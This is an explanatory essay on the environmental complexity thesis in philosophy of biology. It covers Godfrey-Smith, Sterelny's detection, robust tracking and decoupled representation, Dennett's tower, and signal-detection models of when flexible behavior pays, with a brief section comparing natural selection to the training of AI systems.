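# Environmental complexity and the evolution of flexible behavior, in animals and in trained AI systems

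## The thesis and the terms it needs

The environmental complexity thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of biology, that cognition evolved because it lets organisms cope with surroundings that vary and change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith named it in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. The book's opening chapter, *Naturalism and teleology*, states the thesis as follows: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." Philosophers, biologists and builders of simulated organisms have argued about it since.

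Much philosophy of mind concerns what minds consist of and how a physical thing can have thoughts about anything. Godfrey-Smith wanted a theory of what mind does in nature, and perhaps of what it is for. Such a theory can stay neutral about how thinking works, and the psychologist Robin Dunbar noted in his Times Higher Education review of the book that the thesis is compatible with several accounts. But the thesis can be bold, false or nearly empty, depending on what "function", "cognition" and "complexity" mean.

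### Function, cognition, complexity

A trait's function, in the sense used here, is the effect for which selection kept the trait. The heart's function is to pump blood, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and that is why hearts exist today. The thumping noise it makes is a by-product. The thesis is therefore a claim about history, and it would be false if cognition helped animals with varied surroundings now but had spread for some other reason.

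"Cognition" is the loosest of the three words. Anil Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, collected the senses that Godfrey-Smith gives it: a core set of capacities (perception, internal representation, memory, decision making), a "basic mental tool-kit", a means of producing complex behavior, and even an advanced relative of the processes that keep body temperature steady. Seth's complaint is fair, but these senses share the idea of a basic toolkit for controlling behavior with information. Biologists use the word about as broadly. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, adopt a "big tent" account, on which even organisms without brains have minimal forms of cognition. Because the word is so broad, an explanation of cognition may cover a simple animal's response to touch but explain almost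 nothing about human reasoning.

Complexity here means heterogeneity. "Something is simple when it is all the same", Godfrey-Smith writes in a passage that Seth quotes, and something is complex when it has many different states. An environment's complexity is the number of its possible states that matter to the organism and call for different responses. A beach has millions of distinct grains of sand, but the differences among them don't matter to a gull flying over it. Complexity therefore depends on both the organism and its surroundings, and two species in the same pond can live in environments of very different complexity.

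Heterogeneity is also distinct from unpredictability, although critics have questioned how the two are related. Conditions on a shore change greatly but predictably with the tides, and an animal that must behave differently at high and low water still lives in a complex environment in the relevant sense.

### A jellyfish with two ways to live

The jellyfish *Aglantha digitale* flees from predators by swimming rapidly when something touches it. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, use it to show the value of information to a very simple animal. They compare it with a jellyfish that has no touch receptors and swims briskly all the time. With this fixed strategy, the second jellyfish is always ready for a predator, but it burns energy even when there is no predator nearby.

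The touch-sensitive animal can idle while the water is safe. But touch is only a cue, meaning a detectable state that correlates imperfectly with a state that matters. A harmless bump sets off a wasted sprint, and a predator that the receptors miss may kill the animal. The animal benefits overall only if what it saves by idling outweighs the harm from these errors and the burden of maintaining the receptors.

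The receptors are an advantage only if conditions vary. If predators were always close, constant swimming would be best, and if there were none, constant idling would be. In either case the receptors would be a burden with no benefit. The same is true if predators come and go but one response is always best. Even if conditions vary and the best response varies with them, the animal needs touch to be linked to danger. Without that link, it would sprint and idle at random with respect to predators, and it would do better to keep to one policy.

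So flexibility needs variation that matters to the organism and cues the organism can rely on. Seth finds the same two conditions in the 1996 book, where the first is that "distal" states (the predator) vary, and the second is that those states have a stable relation to "proximal" ones (the touch). Even when both conditions are met, flexibility may not be the better strategy. Researchers use mathematical models to work out how reliable the cue must be and how great a burden the machinery can be.

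*Aglantha* shows flexible control, which means using information about circumstances to behave differently in different ones. Mikhalevich and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which behavior is flexible only if experience can change the rules that govern it during the animal's life. A male fruit fly that runs through a rigid courtship sequence whenever he detects the pheromones of a receptive female does not meet the stricter definition, and neither would a jellyfish whose touch response never changes. Both meet the broader definition, which the thesis needs in order to cover the beginnings of cognition as well as its later elaborations.

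### Spencer, Dewey and the direction of explanation

The idea is older than its name. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Spencer's version*, suggests, very cautiously, that the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer was the first to build a theory of mind's place in nature around it. Spencer described life and mind as a continuous adjustment of internal relations to external ones. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Dewey's version*, finds another form of the idea in *Experience and Nature* (1929), by the American pragmatist John Dewey. Dewey held that thinking is useful because actual environments mix the stable with the unstable, which is close to the jellyfish's two conditions. For Spencer, thought deals with a problem by fitting the organism to its surroundings, while Dewey held that it also leads the organism to change them.

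Three terms from the 1996 book make that disagreement easier to follow. An externalist explanation accounts for an organism's inner properties in terms of its environment. An internalist explanation accounts for some of an organism's inner properties in terms of others, that is, its own organization. A constructive explanation accounts for features of the environment in terms of what the organism does to it. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Externalism and internalism*, describes externalist explanations as "outside-in" and treats the environmental complexity thesis as an example.

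These are matters of emphasis, and they depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, repeats an example from the book. In evolutionary game theory, the best behavior for one animal depends on what the others around it do, so the account of that animal is externalist. If we treat the whole population as the system, the same account becomes internalist, because all the factors it cites are now inside the system.

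Godfrey-Smith later said, in an interview that Richard Marshall published as *philosophy of biology*, that he was wrong to defend the thesis in an externalist form and would now start from feedback between organism and environment. In *Complexity revisited* (2017), he still sees value in the thesis itself. The revision matters because organisms alter the conditions that then select them, which biologists call niche construction.

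### Is the thesis a truism?

Sober (1997), in *Is the Mind an Adaptation for Coping with Environmental Complexity?*, posed the thesis as a question. Part of the question is whether the thesis is an empirical claim or close to a truism. Information is useful only to something that can act differently in different conditions. If cognition is simply control by information, then wherever cognition is useful, there must be some variation that it helps to deal with, and we can know this without studying any animals.

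The link between information and variation follows almost directly from the definitions. The claim about function needs further support, because it excludes rivals that could be true. Cognition might have spread as a by-product of some other change in the body, or it might have originated in the body's internal needs. Godfrey-Smith's *Complexity revisited* describes one challenge to the thesis as whether environmental complexity or an internal account better explains how animals came to have a working system of senses and muscles. Dunbar, in Times Higher Education, objected that the book neglects the social brain hypothesis, on which primate brains grew because of the demands of social life. This hypothesis may not be a rival to the thesis, because other animals are part of an animal's environment, and their moods and alliances call for different responses. If those count as environmental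 heterogeneity, the dispute is over whether social life or some other kind of heterogeneity drove the evolution of cognition.

The thesis also predicts where cognition should be absent. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *Adaptive plasticity*, asks when an organism should act on imperfect information and when it should ignore it and "always choose the same option, come what may". Flexibility should fail to evolve where one response suits every state, where cues are too poor, or where the burden of the equipment outweighs its benefit. That burden can be substantial, and Turner and colleagues cite a blowfly whose retina uses 8% of its energy. A population may also cope with a varied environment without any clever individuals, if its members have different fixed traits.

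*The Evolution of the Human Mind*, an essay in the *Rutherford Journal*, observes that almost all animal species that have ever existed were well adapted without being highly intelligent, and that there is no evidence of a general evolutionary trend toward greater cognitive ability. This does not refute the thesis because, as Seth stresses, environmental complexity is supposed to be necessary for cognition, not to produce it every time. But a claim of necessity alone is hard to refute, since a complex environment without cognition is no counterexample. The thesis is therefore useful only through its more specific predictions about cues and costs.

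Testing the thesis requires measuring environmental complexity independently of the traits that complexity is meant to explain. Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, applies the thesis to bacteria and proposes a procedure for identifying, from their genomes, species likely to show complex behavior in a complex niche. This yields a testable prediction. But the same paper reports that microbiologists already treat the number of signaling proteins in a genome as an indicator of how complex the bacterium's surroundings are. Anyone who measures the environment that way cannot then use the proteins as evidence that complex environments produce complex signaling.

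### Flexible behavior and agency

Agency means selecting actions flexibly, by their expected results, in pursuit of goals over time, and it comes in degrees. *Aglantha* has flexible control but hardly any agency. It can sprint away from a touch without estimating what swimming will achieve, comparing it with other actions or keeping any aim once the sprint is over.

Richer behavior does not show whether an animal plans ahead either. Seth retells Herbert Simon's story of an ant crossing a beach. The ant follows one rule: turn right if there is a clump of sand on the left, and left if there is one on the right. Its path looks intricate to a person who cannot see the clumps, but the intricacy comes from the beach. Even an animal that learns may simply repeat whatever worked last time, changing its habits as the world changes without foreseeing anything. Mikhalevich and colleagues grant that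 simpler mechanisms can often explain flexible behavior as well as planning does, but they argue that evolutionary and ecological evidence can help decide between the two.

Flexible control is necessary for agency but not sufficient. Several grades lie between the two, from detecting a single cue to having internal representations that can be used for many actions.

### From selection to training

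A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, and the connections between units carry adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights in small steps to improve a numerical score, so engineers do not write the network's behavior line by line.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are first pretrained by next-token prediction. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely.

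A training environment is the source of the observations, tasks and rewards from which a system learns. It may be a simulated maze, a video game, or a computer desktop with a program that checks whether the system completed the task. The system's actions usually affect what it observes next, unlike in pretraining, where the text stays the same whatever the network predicts.

Training loosely resembles natural selection in that both preserve what works under the conditions at hand. But selection acts on populations that reproduce, while training usually adjusts one network. Using one more cue also takes extra energy for a blowfly but not for a network of a given size, though the network has a limited number of weights to divide among its cues. Predictions about when flexibility brings no net benefit may therefore differ between animals and machines.

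The thesis raises the questions of whether varied training environments push AI systems toward agency and whether narrower ones would hold it back. Even if the thesis held for networks exactly as it does for animals, it would support the second idea more than the first. If heterogeneity is necessary for flexible control, and flexible control is necessary for agency, then a truly uniform training environment should prevent agency. The thesis does not claim that variety produces agency.

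Several kinds of evidence bear on this thesis. Mathematical models can show when flexible control would be advantageous, though not that any lineage evolved it for that reason. In selection experiments, researchers set the environmental variation themselves and see what evolves. Biologists also compare living species, but they have to separate the possible causes after the fact. Because behavior alone doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, researchers also run tests that fool or probe an animal or a network. Training experiments with AI address the question most directly, because an engineer can change the number and variety of environments while holding much of the rest fixed.

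## Three grades of control: detection, robust tracking, decoupled representation

A touch makes the jellyfish *Aglantha* swim, and it can't use that information in any other way. A person who believes that a bear is nearby might run, hide, warn a friend or take another road home. In *Thought in a hostile world* (2003), the philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny describes how evolution could get from such reflexes to such beliefs in stages. He builds on Godfrey-Smith's thesis and pairs each kind of control with the sort of environment that would make it worth having.

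### From one cue to many uses

The simplest mechanism is a detection system, which links a specific cue to a specific response. Sterelny's example is the cockroach, which runs when its hair cells register a gust of air like the one a striking toad makes. Such a system takes few resources to build and run. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, isn't sure that any real animal is purely a detection system, because even Sterelny's examples are a little more flexible than the definition allows, but he keeps the concept as a useful idealization.

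One way to improve on a detection system is to use more cues. To tell their own eggs from the eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests, reed warblers use an egg's size, color, shape and time of appearance, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. This is robust tracking, which means following one feature of the world through several cues, so that the animal can still succeed when one cue fails. For example, a cuckoo egg of the right color may still appear at the wrong time. But the warblers use all of this information for one decision, whether to reject the egg.

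The other improvement is in response breadth, the range of behaviors that one internal state can help to guide. An animal with both improvements has what Sterelny calls decoupled representations, internal states that track the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors" (quoted by Spurrett). Sterelny calls them belief-like, since a belief isn't tied to a particular action either. The belief that it is raining may lead someone to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or, if they like getting wet, go for a walk.

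The vervet monkey, which martial eagles hunt, can illustrate all three grades if we first imagine some simpler monkeys. A monkey that dives into a bush whenever a large shadow passes over it has a detection system. It will also hide from storks, and an eagle that attacks without casting a shadow will catch it. A monkey that combines the shadow with the bird's outline, its manner of flight and the alarm calls of other monkeys is tracking eagles robustly, even if all it does in response is dive into the bush.

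Real vervets show response breadth. In Sterelny's example, a vervet that recognizes a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on other circumstances. The recognition would be fully decoupled if the monkey could also use it for purposes other than defense, such as choosing where to feed tomorrow.

### Transparent, translucent and hostile environments

How much an animal benefits from the more complex grades of control depends on how well the cues it can detect match the states that matter to it. Sterelny calls an environment informationally transparent if the match is simple and reliable. For example, some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, which ant corpses give off as they decay. This cue is enough for the ants as long as only corpses smell of it.

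In a translucent environment, the same kind of thing produces different cues on different occasions, and different kinds of things produce the same cue. An eagle looks different from below than from the side, and a stork may cast a shadow much like an eagle's. Using several cues helps, because two things that share one cue are less likely to share them all.

An environment is opaque with respect to some state if nothing the animal can detect varies with that state. The animal then can't add cues, so it has to follow a fixed policy or go somewhere more informative. Transparency, like complexity, is relative to the animal. A forest may be opaque to one species and translucent to another with a better sense of smell.

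Physical variety causes some translucency, but other organisms cause much of it. Sterelny calls an environment hostile when organisms make it translucent because they benefit from misleading the animal. His title reflects his view that thought is a response to threat, and that enemies are a threat partly because they hide and deceive. Hiding removes cues, and faking makes the remaining cues less reliable, as when a predator copies the flashes fireflies use to find mates.

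Hostility differs from ordinary noise, such as variable weather, because predators and parasites can evolve to defeat the methods an animal uses to read its environment. The more dependably fireflies approach a certain flash, the more a predator gains by producing it. A detection system is especially vulnerable because an enemy has to fake only one cue.

Deception is also limited because, as *The Evolution of the Human Mind* points out, it depends on truthful signals. If most of the flashes came from predators, fireflies that ignored flashes would do better and the trick would stop working. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the animals would be better off if every signal were honest, but each does better still by deceiving honest others. We should therefore expect hostile environments to remain translucent rather than become opaque.

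Hostile environments won't always produce cleverer animals, because more discriminating control evolves only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and there is a feasible way for it to evolve.

### Cheap errors and base rates

Sterelny also conjectured that selection should favor more reliable mechanisms once representations are decoupled. A monkey that dives into a bush needlessly loses a little feeding time, while one that fails to notice an eagle may die. Selection can therefore favor an easily triggered mechanism that makes many minor errors over a stricter one that makes a few serious errors. But if the same internal state guides many behaviors, neither kind of error is always the minor one. A false alarm does little harm if the monkey only looks up, but more if it abandons a good fruit tree.

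In *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (2017), Autzen examined this reasoning with models of evolution in varying environments. He argued that the claim about tightly linked responses, if meant to hold in general, commits the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how common the relevant states are. How often eagles appear matters, as well as how bad it is to miss one.

A small calculation shows why. Give the monkey a payoff of 1 for a correct response, 0.5 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a missed eagle. If $p$ is the probability that an eagle is present, $m$ the proportion of eagles the monkey misses and $f$ the proportion of safe occasions on which it raises a false alarm, its expected payoff is

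$$W = 1 - 0.9\,p\,m - 0.5\,(1-p)\,f$$

Suppose the jumpy mechanism misses 5% of eagles and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe occasions, while the strict one misses 10% and raises a false alarm on 5%. If eagles are present half the time, the jumpy mechanism scores higher, at 0.953 against 0.943. If they are present 1% of the time, the strict mechanism scores higher, at 0.974 against 0.950, even though a missed eagle is as bad as before. With these numbers, the jumpy mechanism is better only if eagles are present more than about 36% of the time.

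This is a mistake, but it is easy to repair. Sterelny could say that the effect of each kind of error on selection depends on how much the error reduces fitness and how often the occasion for it arises. The rest of his account would not need to change.

On decoupled representation, Autzen offers a partial vindication. The conjecture is that selection favors one mechanism over another if it makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other, provided that the animal's internal state makes appropriate behavior more likely. Without that condition, accuracy is useless. The conjecture also does not apply to many pairs of mechanisms. For example, neither the strict nor the jumpy mechanism above is simply more reliable, because each makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

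In the same model, the pressure for accuracy is weaker when the link between state and behavior is loose, because a correct state then leads less reliably to the right behavior. This result seems to count against Sterelny, but it deserves less weight than the others because the model's payoffs depend on whether a predator is present and what the animal does, not on the other circumstances that determine which behavior it chooses. The model therefore leaves out the main advantage of a broad response, which is that the animal can respond to the same eagle in different ways as circumstances require.

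### What counts as decoupled

It is hard to tell whether an animal has response breadth. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, raises a problem that Sterelny had already noted. The vervet may distinguish between eagles that are close, at middle distance and far away, and have one fixed response to each. What looks like flexible use of one representation would then be three finer representations, each tied to its own behavior. Sterelny answers that the representation of a martial eagle as such still has no specific response. Papineau thinks this is fair but prefers a different test.

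His test is whether the same representation leads to different behavior when the animal's motives change. An animal that sees a fruit tree might rest in its shade when it is hot and climb it when it is hungry. The tree looks the same both times, so finer perception can't explain the difference. Many animals may fail this test. Frogs use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities while leaving the others intact. To that extent, each of the frog's visual representations serves one behavior.

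Learning isn't enough to pass the test either. Suppose a hungry rat gets food for pressing a lever after a bell. If it learns only to press when it hears the bell, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it also learns that pressing produces food, it will press only when it wants food, and it could learn to pull a chain at the same bell when it is thirsty. Papineau counts the rat's representation of the bell as decoupled in the second case. He adds that Sterelny's own explanation of some experiments assumes that rats can learn this way.

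The choice of test therefore affects when, and in how many animals, we think decoupled representation evolved. Sterelny conjectured that it arrived late, perhaps when great apes began to track one another's mental states. Papineau would expect it to be much more widespread. Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals, and that Sterelny's definition doesn't capture belief-like representation in any case. If he is right, decoupling is the wrong trait to use in explaining how a few lineages came to have minds like ours. Christensen had already explored an alternative based on internal models in a 2008 KLI project, *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*.

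Walmsley (2022), in a thesis defending Sterelny, replies that the account needs no major revision, though he concedes that it gives few details of the continuity between simple and complex control. Akins and Pollon argue that detection systems can't explain much of even the most basic behavior. In response, Walmsley adds ongoing coordination to the account, because the line between input and output is often blurred while an animal is acting.

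Christensen's objection is most damaging if decoupling is all or nothing. Sterelny described decoupling as "very broad-banded response", which suggests that it comes in degrees, so worms could have a little of it and apes much more. But if nearly every animal has some decoupling, it no longer marks where belief begins, and we need another criterion for that.

Decoupling and response breadth may not be the same thing. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's book, argues that an animal could choose among many behaviors using only immediate cues, or use a long-held memory to make a single yes-or-no decision. Decoupling can also mean independence from a stimulus rather than from a response. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes the popular requirement that a representation be independent of any specific stimulus, so that it can guide behavior when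 that stimulus is absent. An animal could have either kind of independence without much of the other.

### What the animal wants

If a representation doesn't determine what an animal does, something else must. Sterelny denied that desires evolved alongside beliefs for the same reasons. Beliefs, he argued, are useful because the outside world is often translucent or hostile. But the parts of an organism all benefit from its reproduction, so they gain nothing by deceiving one another, and selection should make internal signals such as hunger and thirst clearer over time. Such drives, with a built-in ranking to settle conflicts, can motivate most of what an animal does. He asked what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of feeling thirsty.

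Spurrett replies that a body can be translucent even without hostility. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugars. Temperature sense depends on several types of receptor spread unevenly over the skin. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The body has to combine such signals before they can guide behavior, which is a form of robust tracking applied to the body's own states.

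His other argument seems stronger, because it works even if internal signals are perfect. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and these options differ in the energy they use and the risks they carry. Knowing exactly how cold it is doesn't settle which to choose. Sterelny can answer that a fixed ranking of drives is often good enough, and Spurrett agrees up to a point. But a fixed ranking is brittle in the same way as a detection system, and where a more flexible method is worth the resources it uses, the argument for belief-like states applies to motivation too. *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* suggests that deciding with representations can sometimes be more efficient than deciding by reflex.

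This dispute is partly about what needs explaining. Sterelny used "preference" to mean a represented goal together with the ability to reason about how to reach it. Spurrett agrees that this kind of reasoning is rare in other animals and incomplete in humans, but he expects a general sensitivity to reward to be more widespread. This sensitivity lets an animal rank its options by the reward each is likely to bring. It is already a large part of agency, and an animal could have it without planning.

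Papineau also thinks drives and preferences differ in degree. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value the landmark itself, so even animals with simple drives can acquire new wants. He thinks humans can want more things because they can represent more things.

Papineau finds a sharper divide in causal knowledge. Rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they don't press it, so they are sensitive to whether pressing causes food. But this knowledge may be only a disposition to press when hungry, which can guide only pressing. He therefore thinks we should look for the point at which animals began to represent causal facts explicitly and combine them with other information.

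### Dennett's tower and Godfrey-Smith's network

Sterelny's grades concern how an internal state controls behavior, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test" orders animals by how they come to behave well. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test options internally and discard the bad ones without acting on them. Gregorian creatures, at the top, use social tools, above all language, to draw on what others have discovered. At every level, Dennett saw one process generating variants and another selecting among them.

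In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) asks which of these stages must come before others, or at least always do. Stages can form a tower even within a branching tree of species, if no species has the later ability without the earlier one.

Godfrey-Smith first adds a stage that Dennett left out, the Humean creature, which learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. It need not learn anything about the results of its own actions. This associative learning is extremely common, and researchers have shown it in a nematode worm with 302 neurons and reported it in a sea anemone. Skinnerian learning, which works by reward and punishment, appears in bees, crabs and crickets, among others, but the review of invertebrate learning that Godfrey-Smith uses lists no worms that can do it. Taken at face value, the evidence suggests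 that all Skinnerian creatures are Humean but many Humean creatures are not Skinnerian.

A plausible mechanical reason for this is that a simple association needs only connections that strengthen when neurons fire together, while learning from consequences requires the animal to register what its action led to and use that to adjust its later behavior. Godfrey-Smith is careful about the evidence, since an ability may be missing from the record because nobody tested for it properly, and some specialists doubt that experiments can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning. But if the order is right, it complicates Dennett's picture, because the first kind of learning to evolve was learning which events go together, which, unlike natural selection, isn't a generate-and-test process.

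Above the Skinnerian level of the tower, an animal can have some abilities without the others. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to sizes they haven't seen before. Other animals seem to build internal maps. An animal that understood causes well enough to intervene could see the wind shake fruit from a branch and then shake the branch itself. Bees may have maps, some abstraction and a form of imitation without any rich notion of cause. Researchers have also reported imitation in stingrays and tortoises, so learning from others doesn't require the abilities at the top of the tower.

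Imitation has an especially close connection with environmental change. In a model by Alan Rogers that Godfrey-Smith describes, animals that copy others avoid the loss of fitness that comes with trial and error, so they spread when rare. Once they are common, they often copy one another's outdated behavior after the environment changes, and animals that learn for themselves become more common again. The population settles into a mixture of the two, with an average fitness no higher than if every animal learned by trial and error.

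Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian. A Popperian creature has to assess the consequences of an action internally before performing it, which people can do and some mammals and birds might be able to do. Using information to filter which new behaviors to try isn't enough, because associative learning does that too.

Neither scheme, then, ranks forms of control on a single scale. Sterelny's account is best read as having at least two dimensions, the number of cues an animal uses and the number of behaviors a representation can guide. A reed warbler testing an egg uses many cues to make one decision. A representation could in principle rely on one cue and guide many behaviors, but *Decoupled Representation* reports that Sterelny thought this unlikely to evolve because single cues are too unreliable for that purpose. If Spurrett is right, sensitivity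 to reward is another dimension.

How an animal learns is also a separate question. Sterelny allowed that simple association could produce a detection system, and natural selection could in principle produce a robust tracker that never learns. The early stages of Dennett's sequence probably come in a fixed order, but beyond trial-and-error learning its paths branch and rejoin. An environment that favors using more cues may therefore not favor using what the animal detects in more ways, or the ability to test actions before taking them.

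## Mathematical models of when flexibility pays

The example of the jumpy and strict monkeys left out a third monkey that never hides. If eagles are present 1% of the time, this monkey scores 0.991, higher than the strict monkey (0.974) and the jumpy one (0.950). With those payoffs, even the strict monkey does worse than the one that never hides until eagles are present about 3% of the time. Models of flexible behavior therefore have to compare each detector with the best fixed policy as well as with other detectors.

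### Two states, two behaviors and a cue

The simplest model has two states of the environment and two behaviors. A predator is present with probability $p$, and the animal can flee or stay. Each combination has its own payoff:

| | Predator present | Predator absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | $v_{\text{hit}}$ | $v_{\text{alarm}}$ |
| Stay | $v_{\text{miss}}$ | $v_{\text{calm}}$ |

Fleeing is better when there is a predator, and staying is better when there isn't. We can then define two stakes, $D$ for danger and $E$ for energy:

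$$D = p\,(v_{\text{hit}} - v_{\text{miss}}), \qquad E = (1-p)\,(v_{\text{calm}} - v_{\text{alarm}})$$

An animal that never flees loses $D$ on average compared with one that always knows the truth, and an animal that always flees loses $E$. The best fixed policy therefore loses the smaller of $D$ and $E$.

An animal that follows a cue also loses something, because the cue is imperfect. If it misses a proportion $m$ of predators and raises a false alarm on a proportion $f$ of safe occasions, it loses $mD + fE$. Following the cue is better than both fixed policies only if

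$$mD + fE < \min(D, E)$$

Suppose danger is the larger stake, so that the best fixed policy is to flee all the time. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{1-f}{m} > \frac{D}{E}$$

The left side is the cue's reliability, measured as the chance that the animal stays when staying is safe divided by the chance that it stays when staying is dangerous. The right side is the stake in danger divided by the stake in safety. If the stakes are equal, any cue better than chance is good enough. If the stake in danger is ten times the stake in safety and the animal makes both kinds of error equally often, its error rate has to be below 1 in 11.

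The same reasoning applies to bodies that develop differently in different conditions. *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Alternative Phenotypes* (Moran, 1992) distinguishes the cue that triggers a developmental switch from the selective agent that makes the switch worthwhile. For an insect, for example, the cue might be shortening days, which predict the selective agent, a winter that could kill it.

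In his basic model, Godfrey-Smith took the cue as given and counted only the losses from wrong decisions. He dropped both assumptions in the next chapter of his book, *The signal detection model* (1996), where he asked which cue an organism should use and what the machinery for using it costs. If the sensor costs $K$, the condition becomes

$$mD + fE + K < \min(D, E)$$

Even a perfect sensor, with $m = f = 0$, is therefore worth having only if its burden is less than the smaller stake. When danger is already the larger stake, deadlier predators don't raise this limit, because an animal without a sensor can still flee all the time.

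### Sensors and thresholds that evolve together

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well the evidence distinguishes two states of the environment from how much evidence an animal needs before it acts. Both affect error rates, and Turner and colleagues extended the theory by letting both evolve.

In the model, the strength of the cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 when there is no predator and on $y$ when there is one. A better sensor has a larger $y$, but each unit of $y$ reduces the animal's net benefit by $k$. The animal flees if the cue is stronger than a threshold $t$.

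Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a draw from the bell curve centered on 0 falls below $t$. Then the miss rate is $\Phi(t-y)$ and the false alarm rate is $1 - \Phi(t)$. An animal that uses the cue can spread in a population that always flees if

$$E\,\Phi(t) - D\,\Phi(t-y) > k\,y$$

Turner and colleagues assume that always fleeing is the best fixed policy, so $E$ is smaller than $D$. They define environmental complexity as the ratio $\gamma = E/D$, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how close the two errors are to mattering equally. They call an environment regular when $\gamma$ is low, because one error then matters much more than the other. This definition of complexity is narrower than heterogeneity in general, because their environment always has two states.

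In one of their examples, predators are present a quarter of the time, the four payoffs are 40 for a hit, 0 for a miss, 7 for staying in safety and 0.33 for a false alarm, and $k = 1$. This makes $D$ equal to 10 and $E$ about 5.0, so complexity is about 0.5, and a mutant with a sensor can spread if

$$5.0\,\Phi(t) - 10\,\Phi(t-y) > y$$

Two hypothetical mutants have the same sensor, $y = 1.2$. One has an unbiased threshold, halfway between the centers of the two curves, and the other has a lower threshold and so flees more readily.

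| | Unbiased ($t = 0.6$) | Biased toward fleeing ($t = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Predators missed | 27% | 12% |
| False alarms on safe occasions | 27% | 50% |
| All errors | 27% | 40% |
| Gain over always fleeing, before sensor cost | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| Cost of the sensor | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Only the biased mutant spreads, although it makes more mistakes than the unbiased one. Most of its extra mistakes are needless sprints, and it misses less than half as many predators as the unbiased mutant does.

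Bias therefore makes it easier for sensing to get started. With these payoffs, an unbiased animal needs a sensor of about $y = 1.42$ for sensing to be worthwhile, while an animal with the best possible threshold needs only about 1.05. Turner and colleagues conclude that poor early sensors may have been less of an obstacle than earlier theory suggested. But below 1.05 no threshold makes sensing worthwhile, so in this example the first sensor can't evolve from nothing by tiny steps. Mutation also has to supply a suitable threshold with the sensor, since a bias toward staying makes things worse.

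### How regularity can improve sensing or remove it

Once animals that use the cue have spread, selection acts on both the sensor and the threshold. If $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve, the best combination satisfies

$$E\,\varphi(t) = k, \qquad D\,\varphi(y-t) = k$$

In the example above, this gives $t \approx 1.18$ and $y \approx 2.84$, with a 5% chance of missing a predator when one is present and a 12% chance of a false alarm when none is. The best $t$ rises with $E$, and the best gap $y - t$ rises with $D$. Sensor quality $y$ is the sum of $t$ and this gap, so it increases with either stake, while bias depends on the difference between $t$ and the gap.

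This may explain why some animals have sharp senses but partly disregard what they detect. Turner and colleagues give the example of mosquitoes that specialize in biting humans, which are good at detecting human odor and attack very readily when they smell it. If humans are an especially valuable source of food, missing one is a large loss, which favors both a better sensor and a lower threshold for attacking.

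A high value of $D$ favors better sensors in animals that already use the cue, but it also lowers $\gamma$ and makes always fleeing harder to beat. Turner and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how good the sensor is when the environment changes.

In their example of such a change, $D$ starts at 8.75, $E$ is 7.5 and $k$ is 0.15. Then predators become deadlier and $D$ doubles to 17.5, so complexity falls from 0.86 to 0.43. Two populations face this change, both with unbiased thresholds. Before the change, the population with a poor sensor, $y = 0.5$, gained 0.98 over constant fleeing, minus only 0.075 for the sensor. Afterward it does worse than constant fleers by 2.5, so they replace it. The population with a better sensor, $y = 2$, still gains 3.5, minus 0.3 for the sensor. It survives, and selection continues to improve its sensor toward an optimum that has risen from about 5.0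 to about 5.2.

Turner and colleagues describe this as regularity promoting the elaboration of cognition. Regularity and better sensing do increase together in their example, but the higher stakes favor the better sensing. Regularity also increases only because the stake that grew was already the larger one. If we instead lowered complexity to the same 0.43 by halving what the animal gains from staying when it is safe, the best sensor would get worse, falling from about 5.0 to about 4.7, because less is at stake overall.

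### When everyone makes the same mistake

Average payoffs predict evolution well if animals make mistakes independently, but they can be misleading if one bad cue causes a whole generation to make the same mistake. A lineage that triples in one generation and falls to a third of its size in the next is back where it started, even though the average of 3 and 1/3 is well above 1. When fitness varies between generations, the appropriate measure is the geometric mean, which depends on the average logarithm of fitness.

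Selection based on geometric mean fitness can favor bet-hedging instead of flexibility. Bet-hedging gives up some average success to reduce the risk of disaster, and it requires no information about the environment. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual has a middling trait that is tolerable in all conditions. In diversifying bet-hedging, a parent produces offspring of different kinds, such as seeds that germinate in different years, so that some are suited to whatever conditions occur.

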